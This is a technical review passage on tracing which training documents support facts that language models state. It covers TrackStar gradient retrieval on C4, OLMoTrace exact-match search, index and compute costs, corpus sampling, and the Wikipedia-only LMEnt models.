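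Facts seldom appear in C4 in a benchmark's wording. When Dodge and colleagues filled in the LAMA templates with TREx facts, producing sentences such as "Dante was born in Florence", only 1,585 of the 34,014 sentences appeared word for word in C4. The templates in Chang and colleagues' tests, which end in phrases like "the following country:", must be even rarer. BM25 still does well on C4 because it needs only the name and the answer to appear in the same passage.

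### Influential passages that do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues sorted TrackStar's top ten passages for each query by how they relate to the fact. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top passages support the fact, and about another 40% contain at least part of one entity's name, such as a surname. Over all queries, 62% of the top passages contain at least one significant word of the answer.

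The paper also shows the top passage for each of ten randomly chosen queries. Only one of these passages, an article that calls Fran Drescher the star of the series *Happily Divorced*, clearly states the fact in its query. For the query that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage says that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which is the same relation with a different subject and answer.

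Many other passages share only a name with the query. The model correctly answers that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the capital of Ethiopia, but neither of TrackStar's top two passages for this query mentions him. The first is a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second is a reader's comment on a song by the singer Alemayehu Eshete, with "Addis Ababa" in the title. Chang and colleagues suggest that for an obscure person the model may rely on statistical associations, such as the one between a first name and a country. Training on these two passages could well strengthen such associations.

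In other cases, a passage supports the answer only indirectly. For the query "Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language was Dutch", the top passage is a family history. It says that he was born in Amsterdam and that his ancestors came from the Netherlands, but it doesn't mention a language. A reader would conclude that he spoke Dutch, and the model may have learned to make the same connection, but the passage still counts as a distractor.

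Some of the passages TrackStar retrieves are noise. For the query that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top-ranked passage advertises a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues also found long, repetitive texts, such as a page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in" followed by various lists of languages. TrackStar ranked that page third for the model's wrong answer that something called Présent is in English.

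Scaling gradients to unit length does not remove these texts, and may even favour them. Suppose a passage has *n* sentences whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another. If one sentence has a cosine of *c* with the query and the others have zero, the whole passage has a cosine of:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A 20-sentence article with one highly relevant sentence, at *c* = 0.9, then scores only 0.20. A page that repeats one loosely related sentence 20 times, at *c* = 0.3, still scores 0.3 because every repeat points in the same direction. Real gradients are less regular, but the example shows how repetition can outscore a proper statement of the fact. Splitting C4 into shorter passages would reduce the problem but make the index much larger.

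The share of supporting passages drops again for the most common facts, where at least 10,000 passages name both entities. Part of the reason is faulty queries, such as one that asks which country "City" is in and expects "Finland", because the automatic labels treat a common noun as a name. Saturation may also contribute, since a model learns very common facts early in training.

It is unclear how many of the passages that do not state the fact influenced the answer. The average tail-patch score of +2.11 shows that TrackStar's passages as a group raise the answer's probability, but a few strong passages could produce that average even if most had no effect. Reporting the score separately for passages with shared names, passages with shared relations, and noise would answer much of this question.

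### Tracing wrong answers

Chang and colleagues also traced the model's mistakes. For the 1,592 queries it got wrong, they used its wrong answer in place of the right one.

At least one of TrackStar's top ten passages supported the model's answer in 28.5% of these cases. Many of the answers were actually correct. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where TREx lists "comedian", and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where TREx lists Australia, and both countries have a park of that name.

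When the model answered wrongly, only 7.1% of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported its answer. A much larger share matched just part of a name, which suggests that most of the model's mistakes were guesses from partial information rather than false claims copied from a web page. However, TrackStar can miss a source that exists, and BM25 would be better for checking whether C4 contains the false claim.

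### Larger models and longer training

TrackStar's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences rose with model size and training. Chang and colleagues took this as a sign that better models rely more on texts that state a fact.

The comparison behind this finding is fairly well controlled. All three models were trained on C4 in the same order, and their accuracy on the wider set of facts rises with size, from 16.3% to 28.0% and 32.4%. Compression is unlikely to have caused the trend, because reducing every gradient to 65,536 numbers loses more detail for the largest model, which should lower its score.

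But the C4 test used only the finished eight-billion-parameter model. Repeating the search with the two smaller models would show whether the trend holds in the text they were trained on. Each would need its own 87-terabyte index, because the compressed gradients are the same length for every model.

### What other researchers can repeat

Chang and colleagues released their prompts, the models' outputs and a website for browsing the retrieved passages, but not the models themselves. Anyone can download C4, so other researchers can rerun BM25 on the same corpus or check by hand whether a retrieved passage states the fact. Without the models, they can't compute new gradients or tail-patch scores for them. Bergson includes an open version of TrackStar for use on other models, but a comparable test needs a model whose weights and full training data are public.

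## Text search over the full training data of Pythia and OLMo

Because the training data of Pythia and OLMo is public, researchers can search all of it for words without computing any gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares an OLMo model's output with all the text the model trained on and returns matching documents within seconds. It was the first system to do this for trillions of tokens. The matches show where a phrase occurs in the training data, but not whether the model learned a fact there.

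### How OLMoTrace finds matches

OLMoTrace looks for stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in the training data. Checking every stretch against every document would take far too long, so it uses an index built with infini-gram, a search engine that Liu and others released in 2024.

The index is a suffix array. A suffix is the text from any given word to the end of the corpus, and the array lists all the suffixes in dictionary order. For a corpus that consists only of "Dante was born in Florence", the array has five entries:

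- born in Florence
- Dante was born in Florence
- Florence
- in Florence
- was born in Florence

Suppose a model writes "born in Rome". The phrase is not in the list, but it would go directly after "born in Florence". The entry that shares the longest opening with a phrase is always next to where the phrase would go, so the system only needs to compare the phrase with the entries just before and after that position. In this case, it finds that "born in" occurs in the corpus and "born in Rome" does not. One lookup therefore gives the longest match that starts at a particular word.

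Each step of a lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so a lookup in a corpus of trillions of tokens takes only about 40 steps. The real index sorts tokens rather than letters and has 12 parts. With two disk reads per step in each part, each token of the output requires about 960 reads. At 80,000 reads per second, an output of 100 tokens takes 1.2 seconds.

OLMoTrace starts a lookup at every token and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't begin or end in the middle of a word, or continue past a full stop or line break.

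Many of the remaining matches are stock phrases such as "is one of the most". To filter them out, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match *s*:

$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

Here *p(t)* is the share of all training tokens that are token *t*. The system keeps the matches with the lowest *P(s)*, one for every 20 tokens of output. A low *P(s)* means the match is long, contains rare words, or both.

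This filter can work against names, which matter most in fact tracing. Suppose each common word makes up 1% of the training data and each word of a rare name makes up one millionth. A two-word name then has a *P(s)* of 10⁻¹², which ranks it ahead of a phrase of five common words (10⁻¹⁰) but behind a phrase of seven (10⁻¹⁴).

For each match it keeps, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. If 1,000 documents contain the phrase, each has a 1% chance of being retrieved. The system then merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the whole response as the query.

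OLMoTrace uses BM25 only to reorder documents that already contain an exact match, whereas Chang and colleagues used it to score every passage in their test on C4. BM25 therefore can't help OLMoTrace find a page that states the same fact in different words.

### Scale, speed and model coverage

For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMoTrace searches the data from every stage of training:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
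|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |
| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion |

The datasets from the later training stages are small but can contain the closest match. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo solves a competition maths problem that involves counting the ways to choose four things from ten. The line of its solution that calculates this number as 210 appears word for word in the post-training data.

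Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 conversations from internal use at Ai2. The responses averaged 458 tokens, and the system took an average of 4.46 seconds to find the matches and retrieve the documents. It ran only on CPUs and kept its index on 40 terabytes of disk.

TrackStar's index of C4 is 87 terabytes. C4 has 198 billion tokens, counted the same way as in the table, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for a public search service. OLMoTrace therefore searches about 23 times as much text with less than half the storage. Its index also doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so the same index works for every checkpoint trained on the same data.

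HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* lists the three models that OLMoTrace worked with at launch: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct. *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) reports that Ai2 had added Olmo 3-Think (32B) by November 2025. In December 2025, Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3.1 Think, which trained for longer on the same reinforcement learning data, so an index for the earlier model should cover it too. Ai2's November 2026 announcement of the Olmicro models does not mention OLMoTrace.

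### What the relevance ratings measure

A human expert rated the first five documents for each of the 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 means a different topic, 2 means the right topic in a slightly different context, and 3 means a direct match in topic and scope. The first document averaged 1.90, and the first five averaged 1.43.

GPT-4o rated the same documents slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's. Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o to choose better settings. For example, switching from the longest matches to those with the lowest *P(s)* raised the share of first documents scoring 2 or 3 from 57% to 64%, or by seven documents out of 98.

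With the final settings, the first document scored 1.82 on average, and the first five scored 1.50. About 63% of first documents and 55% of the first five scored at least 2. These figures may be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues seem to have tuned and tested the system on the same conversations. They also report no human ratings for the final version.

The ratings measure whether a document is on the right topic, which is an easier standard to meet than supporting a specific fact. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo generated the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. A page about the tower's architecture could get a high rating without mentioning the fair.

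A document can match a phrase in a model's output without being the source of its claims. Simon Willison asked Olmo 3-Think for a conference biography of himself, and the model wrongly wrote that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents that OLMoTrace displayed seemed relevant to him. One match was "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about someone else. This is only one test, but such results are to be expected from a filter that can select long runs of ordinary words over names.

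### Why a complete search has no fact-tracing score

OLMoTrace has no MRR or recall for fact tracing, because nobody has labelled which of the 3.2 billion documents state a given fact. Ratings of the first five documents give a rough idea of how many results are useful, but not of how many useful documents the search missed. An entailment model could label the retrieved documents, as in the C4 experiment, but would still miss any supporting passage that no method retrieved.

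The system does not measure influence either. Liu and colleagues assume that training texts with the same wording as an output probably influenced it, but they warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence that it is true. A tail-patch test could check the assumption, but they did not run one.

Exact matching also misses paraphrases. "Florence is the city where Dante was born" states the same fact as "Dante was born in Florence", but the longest phrase they share is "Dante was born". If the second sentence appears anywhere in the training data, OLMoTrace drops the shorter match because it lies inside the longer one, so an exact copy can hide every document that states the fact differently.

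A test on code gives some idea of how much small changes in wording matter. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) searched for the sources of code fragments among 100,000 snippets. They changed some of the names in the fragments, as a language model might when adapting code for a user. Each word of more than three characters that occurred at least three times in a fragment had a 20% chance of being replaced with a random string.

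They compared OLMoTrace with two other methods. Winnowing, a standard technique for detecting plagiarism, turns short sequences of characters into fingerprints and measures how many fingerprints two programs share. HybridSourceTracker, their own method, uses an embedding model to choose 100 candidates and then ranks them with Winnowing. The scores are MRR multiplied by 100.

| Tokens in the fragment | OLMoTrace | Winnowing | HybridSourceTracker |
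|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 31.4 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 53.4 | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| 240 | 59.1 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| 480 | 67.3 | 97.8 | 99.3 |

OLMoTrace did best on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed word. At 60 tokens it trailed HybridSourceTracker by 45 points. Gurioli and colleagues explain that each renamed word splits a match into short pieces that also occur in many other programs. Winnowing loses only the fingerprints that overlap a renamed word, and the rest still match the source.

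The table probably overstates the effect of renaming. Gurioli and colleagues give no OLMoTrace scores for unchanged code, and two of OLMoTrace's rules would lower its scores there too. Its matches stop at line breaks and full stops, which are common in code, and it would normally keep only three matches from a 60-token fragment.

The comparison is also uneven because OLMoTrace's scores are for renamed fragments, while the other two methods' scores come from a test that applied the renaming procedure only half the time. This difference can't explain most of the gap, because HybridSourceTracker's average score fell by only four points when Gurioli and colleagues raised the chance of replacing a word from 10% to 60%.

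### Counting pairs of phrases in the Pile

Searching for documents that contain two phrases anywhere in their text finds matches even when the wording between the phrases differs. Before OLMoTrace existed, *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of search on the Pile, Pythia's training data, to measure how closely Pythia's performance on a task follows the frequency of related text.

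Wang and colleagues took short sequences of words, called n-grams, from example questions and answers. They used an embedding model to select pairs in which the question phrase *b* and the answer phrase *a* have related meanings. An invented example is "Dante was born" and "Florence". They then counted the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases, *C(a, b)*, and divided by the count for the question phrase alone:

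$$P(a \mid b) = \frac{C(a,b)}{C(b)}$$

If Pythia's answers follow the frequencies in its training data, it should also assign a high probability to pairs with a high *P(a | b)*. Wang and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the pairs by either probability gives the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 with three-word phrases and grew with model size. For MMLU benchmark questions that mainly require knowledge, it exceeded 0.25 but fell as models grew. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

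They also tried infini-gram's estimate of the next word, which comes from the longest exact match in the corpus. For TriviaQA, its correlation with Pythia's probabilities stayed below 0.25. Pairs of separate phrases therefore predicted the model's answers better than exact wording did. This is another reason to doubt that the longest word-for-word match is the best guide to where a model learned a fact.

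In models with more than 410 million parameters, accuracy also tended to rise with the number of matching pairs in the Pile. But the study related performance on a whole task to how often matching text appeared, and did not rank the possible sources of individual answers. A fact that appears in many documents may also be easier to guess from related facts, so a correlation does not show that the model learned the fact from the counted documents.

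To look for a causal link, Wang and colleagues ran TracIn on several Pythia checkpoints, using 50 randomly chosen documents per test example. Documents with both phrases had more estimated influence than documents with only the answer phrase, and at the largest model size the estimates were highest for TriviaQA. This suggests that searching for pairs is a sensible way to find candidates. The evidence about whole documents is weaker, because each document's gradient covered only the answer phrase. Wang and colleagues also didn't remove any documents and retrain.

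In 2024, they already described Pythia and the Pile as slightly outdated. They also noted that WIMBD, the tool they used to count pairs, had trouble with a corpus as large as Dolma. OLMoTrace has since made exact search practical on a corpus larger than Dolma, but it doesn't count pairs.

### Looking up benchmark facts in the training data

With an open corpus, a researcher can test the training mismatch by checking whether a benchmark's supporting passages were in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues searched for 8-word and 14-word overlaps between the Pile and their test sets to rule out that Pythia had seen the test questions, and found none. The same search works for supporting passages.

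Infini-gram's public service has indexes of the Pile's training set, C4, Dolma and the training data of OLMo 2. Its documentation lists none for Olmo 3. Most searches take tens of milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds each, searching for 10,000 benchmark sentences would take about eight minutes, plus network delays.

The lookup could begin with the exact sentence, such as "Dante was born in Florence". If the count is zero, a second search can look for the two names near each other:

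> Dante OR Alighieri AND Florence OR Firenze

The service applies OR before AND, so this query finds places where either form of one name occurs near either form of the other. By default, the names can be at most 100 tokens apart, and users can raise this limit to 1,000. Someone must still read the results or run an entailment model on them, because a page can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace.

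The two searches sort a benchmark's facts into three groups:

- facts whose benchmark sentence is in the training data;
- facts that the training data states only in other words;
- facts for which neither search finds support.

A researcher can then compare a gradient method's scores across the groups, with the same model and pool. If the method scores much higher on the first group, the training mismatch may be lowering its scores on the others. Facts with an exact copy in the corpus are probably also more common, so the comparison should match facts by how often their names occur together. BM25 can serve as a further check because it doesn't use the model. If its scores differ between groups in the same way, the cause is probably the wording or difficulty of the queries.

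A search can return a count of zero even when the corpus contains relevant documents. An exact search misses a sentence if its punctuation or spacing has changed, and a search for two names misses pages that replace one of them with a pronoun. An index of people and places could catch those pages. Searches for very common words can also miss documents, because when a term has more than 50,000 matches, the service examines only a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it. Suppose that 20 million documents contain "USA" and 200 of these also mention Carleton College nearby. The sample would contain an average of 0.5 relevant documents, so the search would return zero about 60% of the time. Raising the limit to the maximum of 500,000 would increase the average to five and make a false zero unlikely.

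For Pythia, researchers should also check any match in the Pile against the reconstructed training batches.

Wikipedia supplies only a small share of Dolma, as it does of C4. Soldaini and colleagues list 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of Dolma's 3,059 billion, and 6.2 million documents out of its 4,367 million, about 0.14% in both cases. But Dolma includes Wikipedia as a separate source, so it may still contain most of the Wikipedia sentences in a benchmark.

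## Gradient methods on open models: sampling the corpus or training on a small one

Word search can cover all of OLMo 2's training data, but it can't measure influence. A gradient method could estimate influence, and Pythia and OLMo have the public weights and data it needs. But as of December 2026, no published study seems to trace facts with gradients over all of the Pile or an OLMo corpus. Researchers have instead sampled a large corpus or trained models on a small one.

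### The cost of covering a full corpus

TrackStar's index takes up 87 terabytes for C4's 365 million passages, and its size depends on the number of texts, not their length. For the 3.08 billion documents in OLMo 2's pretraining data, the same kind of index would take up:

$$87\text{ TB} \times \frac{3{,}081}{365} \approx 730\text{ TB}$$

These documents are also nearly three times as long as C4's passages on average, so a single sentence would contribute even less to its document's gradient. Splitting them into passages of C4's length would avoid this, but the index would grow to about 2,000 terabytes.

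Computing the gradients takes about as many operations as training on the corpus once, because each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass. By a common rule of thumb, a model with *P* parameters needs about 6*PT* operations for *T* tokens. The last column of the table applies this rule to a model with one billion parameters, assuming an H200 processor sustains 400 trillion operations per second.

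| Training data | Texts | Tokens | Index size | H200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million passages | 198 billion | 87 TB | 800 |
| Pythia's training batches | 146 million sequences | 300 billion | 35 TB | 1,250 |
| OLMo 2 pretraining data | 3,081 million documents | 4,575 billion | 730 TB | 19,000 |

The GPU-hours needed grow in proportion to the model's size. OLMo 2 32B would need about 600,000 GPU-hours, or 25 days on 1,024 H200s. These are minimum figures because they leave out the compression and the correction matrices.

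*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia was trained for 143,000 steps with 1,024 sequences each, and the Pythia row is based on those figures. A full index for Pythia would be less than half the size of the one Chang and colleagues built for C4, so storage alone doesn't explain why nobody seems to have made one.

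Nishida and colleagues sampled only 1,000 sequences from each interval between checkpoints, or about 0.1% for most of the run. They measured how far each sequence moved the model towards its final parameters, rather than tracing facts. They found that literature mattered more early in training, while science and technology mattered more later.

To avoid repeating the training, they treated every sequence in an interval as if the model had read it at the interval's first checkpoint. TracIn relies on a similar shortcut, so their check of its accuracy also matters for fact tracing. On the smallest Pythia model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact values late in training, but only 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Gradients from saved checkpoints may therefore be a poor guide to what the model learned early in training.

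### Smaller indexes

One way to shrink an index is to store each number less precisely. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, keep only the sign of each number in the compressed gradient, plus the numbers' average absolute value for each weight matrix. If the numbers are 3, −1 and 2, the index stores plus, minus, plus and an average of 2. The query's gradient keeps its exact values. Since a sign takes one bit, the index can cover many more directions in the same amount of storage.

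On OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, this method used less than 16 kilobytes per text, compared with 262 kilobytes for TrackStar. It reproduced the rankings of an uncompressed influence estimate about as well as methods that used over 100 times the storage. At 16 kilobytes each, OLMo 2's pretraining documents would take up about 50 terabytes, not much more than OLMoTrace's index. But Heo and colleagues' OLMo 2 tests used fine-tuning data, and they checked their scores against retraining only for the much smaller GPT-2.

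A smaller index also makes each search faster. Li and colleagues timed LoGRA on 1,000 queries and 233,000 texts. It took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading stored gradients. Their own compressed version took seven seconds. Reading a 730-terabyte index at five gigabytes per second would take about 40 hours. Li and colleagues' largest test covered 3.8 million texts, about 0.1% of the number in OLMo 2's pretraining data.

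### Scoring texts as they stream past

Bergson, the library with an open version of TrackStar, can also work without an index (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, *Bergson*, 2026). In this mode, it computes the gradients of the queries first. It then reads the training texts one batch at a time, scores each text's gradient against every query, saves the scores and discards the gradient. Bergson never writes the training gradients to disk, so it doesn't need to compress them, which removes one source of error. At four bytes per score, the scores for all 3.08 billion documents would take up about 12 gigabytes per query.

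Streaming requires another pass over the whole corpus for each new query added later. It therefore suits a benchmark with a fixed list of facts, but a public tool like OLMoTrace, where users keep asking new questions, would need a stored index. TrackStar also needs its correction matrix before scoring starts, which requires an extra pass or an estimate from a sample.

Quirke and colleagues compared four methods in the library by fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retraining it 400 times on parts of the data. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the retrained models' results.

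| Method | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | one checkpoint, uncompressed gradients | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | one checkpoint, compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is by far the most accurate, but it requires running the training and saving the intermediate states, which for OLMo would mean pretraining the model again. SOURCE looks more practical because Pythia and OLMo both have public checkpoints. TrackStar is the easiest to scale and was the least accurate here, although it compressed each weight matrix's gradient to only 1,024 numbers, a quarter of what Chang and colleagues kept for each of their 16 gradient matrices.

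Bergson also includes a dataset of synthetic facts and a command that calculates MRR and recall. These would make a full-corpus test easier to set up, but Quirke and colleagues do not report one. They measured how adding processors speeds up gradient collection on ten million tokens, using Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters.

### BM25 and influence on 100,000 documents

Anders and colleagues measured how often BM25 and an influence estimate select the same documents. They drew 100,000 random documents from DCLM, a public web corpus, and cut each to 300 tokens. Their 100 prompts were sentence openings such as "The capital city of France is" and "Before going to bed, one should always". Each query combined a prompt with OLMo2-1B's continuation of it. The study had no labels for supporting passages, so it has no MRR or recall.

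Anders and colleagues estimated influence with EK-FAC, an inverse-Hessian method, and ranked documents by the absolute value of the score. A document that makes the continuation less probable can therefore rank as high as one that makes it more probable.

| | In the other method's top 100 | In its top 1,000 | In its top 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's top 100 | 11% | 34% | about 80% |
| EK-FAC's top 100 | 11% | 28% | about 65% |
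| Expected by chance | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |

An overlap of 11% is far above chance, but 89 of the 100 documents still differ. The overlap ranged from almost complete on some queries to none on others. With a plain dot product of gradients, it was only 1%. Anders and colleagues conclude that better influence estimates agree more with BM25.

The overlap may have little to do with what OLMo learned from these documents. Anders and colleagues got similar results when they used the same 100,000 documents for five other models, including Llama, Gemma and GPT-2 models, whether or not those models had trained on them. An influence estimate and BM25 can agree because both give high scores to texts that resemble the query.

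Anders and colleagues suggest using BM25 to make a shortlist and then ranking it by influence. To test this, they mixed each method's top 100 documents with 100 random ones and checked whether the other method could tell the top documents from the random ones. EK-FAC scored one of BM25's top documents above a random document 83% of the time, while BM25 did the same for EK-FAC's top documents only 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

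They take the 83% as support for a BM25 shortlist, but it shows only that EK-FAC tends to give high scores to the documents BM25 selects. A shortlist also has to contain the influential documents, and the weaker figure of 63% is the relevant one for that. In the table, a shortlist of BM25's top 20,000 keeps only about 65 of EK-FAC's top 100, even though it includes a fifth of the pool. A fifth of OLMo 2's pretraining data would be over 600 million documents.

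It is also unclear whether the overlap between the two methods would be similar for the top 100 of OLMo 2's 3.08 billion documents. The top 100 of 100,000 documents are the top 0.1%, which would be about three million documents in the full corpus.

Anders and colleagues' estimate of 20 days on 1,024 H200s for 1,000 prompts and a billion documents looks about 100 times too low. They count one H200 as 3.27 V100s, so scaling up from their hour on 16 V100s for one prompt and 100,000 documents gives:

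$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 16\text{ V100 hours}}{3.27 \times 1{,}024} \approx 48{,}000\text{ hours} \approx 2{,}000\text{ days}$$

The 20-day figure would be right if the hour had covered all 100 prompts. But most of the 2,000 days would be repeated work. Computing each document's gradient once and scoring it against every query, as Bergson does, would take far less time.

### The chance that a supporting passage survives

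For fact tracing, the main problem with a random sample is that it may not contain the source. Suppose the sample keeps a fraction *f* of the corpus and *m* documents state the fact. The sample misses any one of them with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>m</sup>. The chance that at least one survives is therefore:

$$P = 1-(1-f)^m$$

The smallest sample in this table keeps about one document in 31,000.

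| Documents that state the fact | 100,000 of 3.08 billion | 1% of the corpus | 10% of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 28% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The sample would need about nine million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one of 1,000 supporting documents. If the corpus contained only ten supporting documents, the sample would need about 800 million documents, or 26% of the corpus.

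Sampling therefore loses rare facts first, and these are also the facts for which a single document is most likely to have made a difference. The facts that remain are mostly common ones, stated in so many documents that removing one document would hardly change the model.

Sampling also removes distractors, so a supporting document that remains in the sample ranks higher than it would in the full corpus, as in FTRACE's small pools. Adding all the supporting passages back, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, ensures that the sample contains them, but the missing distractors still make the scores too high.

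### A sample of Dolma 3 sorted by topic and format

The largest study of this kind on an OLMo model traced skills instead of facts. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of text help OLMo3-7B answer questions about social situations and about science. Removing duplicates from Dolma 3 left 1.26 billion documents. They sorted most of these into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and took up to 10,000 documents from each group, for a sample of 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.

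They used Bergson's version of TrackStar to score every document against questions from four benchmarks, then averaged the scores in each group because the scores for individual documents were too noisy to interpret. That is discouraging for fact tracing, which depends on individual documents. But the scores may be less noisy for fact tracing, because a rare fact may come from just a few documents, whereas thousands probably contribute a little to a broad skill.

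Matlin and colleagues took the document gradients from the base model but the question gradients from the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The score therefore compares gradients from two different sets of parameters, which may be another source of noise.

To check the results, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn text from the high-scoring groups and compared the damage with the effect of unlearning random text on the same topics. On SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, unlearning the high-scoring text lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random text. On the other three benchmarks, the difference was between −0.26 and +0.20 points. So even when averaged over thousands of documents, the scores clearly predicted the effect of unlearning on only one of the four benchmarks. They also report that unlearning had a selective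 effect in two other open models, but that which groups were helpful differed between training corpora.

Taking the same number of documents from each group discards a larger share of the large groups, so a fact whose supporting documents are in a large group is more likely to lose all of them. The ten largest groups hold 27.8% of the tokens, which suggests about 30 million documents each. A sample of 10,000 from such a group has only a 28% chance of including any of 1,000 supporting documents. In a group of 100,000, the same sample keeps one document in ten, so it has a 65% chance of including at least one of just ten supporting documents.

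### LMEnt: a small corpus with every entity annotated

Training a model on a small corpus makes it possible to rank all the text it was trained on. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models on English Wikipedia alone. The models have 170 million, 600 million or one billion parameters, and the four of each size were trained for one, two, four and six passes over the text. The corpus has 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million chunks.

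The rule of thumb above suggests that computing a gradient for every chunk would take only about 15 H200 hours with the largest model. TrackStar's index would take up 2.5 terabytes.

Gottesman and colleagues annotated the whole corpus with the people, places and other entities it mentions. They combined three sources:

- **Hyperlinks.** Wikipedia's editors have already linked many names to the right article.
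- **Entity linking.** A model matches other names to entries in Wikidata, a database that gives each entity a unique identifier.
- **Coreference resolution.** Another model connects words such as "he" or "the team" to the name they refer to.

Together these produced about 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, the annotations distinguish "Buffalo" the football team from "Buffalo" the city. They also mark "the team" as a mention of the Buffalo Bills, which a search for the name would miss.

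A user can look up every chunk that mentions an entity and the training step that used it. This is more precise than with Pythia because every chunk comes from a single article and only about 33 million tokens separate consecutive checkpoints, compared with about two billion for most of Pythia's training.

### Entity search and string search

Gottesman and colleagues compared their entity search with string search on 1,000 entities. The string searches used exact names, with and without matching capitals, and also added each entity's known aliases. For each method and entity, they took up to 100 of the retrieved chunks and used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether the match referred to the entity.

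Entity search found more correct chunks than string search for between 66.3% and 80.4% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. The abstract describes this as outperforming existing tools "by as much as 80.4%", but the figure is a share of entities, not the size of the improvement. When both methods retrieve more than 100 chunks, comparing samples of 100 shows which results are more accurate but doesn't show which method finds more of the mentions.

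Entity search's clearer advantage is accuracy. At least 97% of the chunks it returned were correct, even far down the list. This fell to 84% for string search with exact names and capitals, and to 27% for string search that included aliases and ignored capitals. Adding aliases brought in so many false matches here that the results got worse overall, even though it should help a search find more mentions.

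For fact tracing, entity search could supply candidates by finding chunks that mention both the subject and the answer. A person or an entailment model still has to check which chunks state the fact, as with a word search for two names. Gottesman and colleagues did not compare entity search with BM25 or an embedding model.

### What the LMEnt models learned

The LMEnt models recall few rare facts. The best of them scored 7.4% on PopQA, a set of questions about entities in Wikidata, compared with 8.7% for Pythia-1.4B, 10.4% for OLMo-1B and 13.9% for OLMo-2-1B. But on questions whose subject and answer often appear together, it scored 66%, about the same as Pythia-1.4B and OLMo-1B. These common facts would be the easiest to use in a tracing test, because the model has learned many of them.

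The number of chunks that mention both entities predicted accuracy better than other measures, such as how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Gottesman and colleagues also tested the one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and found that it forgot some facts between tests, including very common ones, while learning some rare ones. The finished model may therefore know a fact from a late chunk, even if it had first learned that fact from an earlier chunk and then forgotten it. Gradients from several checkpoints could help to show whether the model kept a fact or relearned it.

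Gottesman and colleagues did not run a gradient method on LMEnt, but the corpus would suit one well. The pool would contain every text the model trained on, and the annotations would help researchers find supporting passages. Researchers could also delete the top-ranked chunks for a set of facts and retrain many times, since one pass over the corpus with the smallest model takes less than three H200 hours by the same rule of thumb.

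*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) shows that this works on an even smaller scale, although it studies grammar. The researchers trained models with about 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They scored the influence of every sentence, removed some and retrained.

### What a Wikipedia-only corpus can't show

The LMEnt models avoid the training mismatch because they were trained only on the texts in the pool, but those texts differ from the training data of most language models. Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it contains few contradictions. Web training data may repeat the same fact on thousands of pages, in different words and alongside false versions. Results from LMEnt can't show how influence spreads across so many copies, or whether a method can find the page that led to a false answer.

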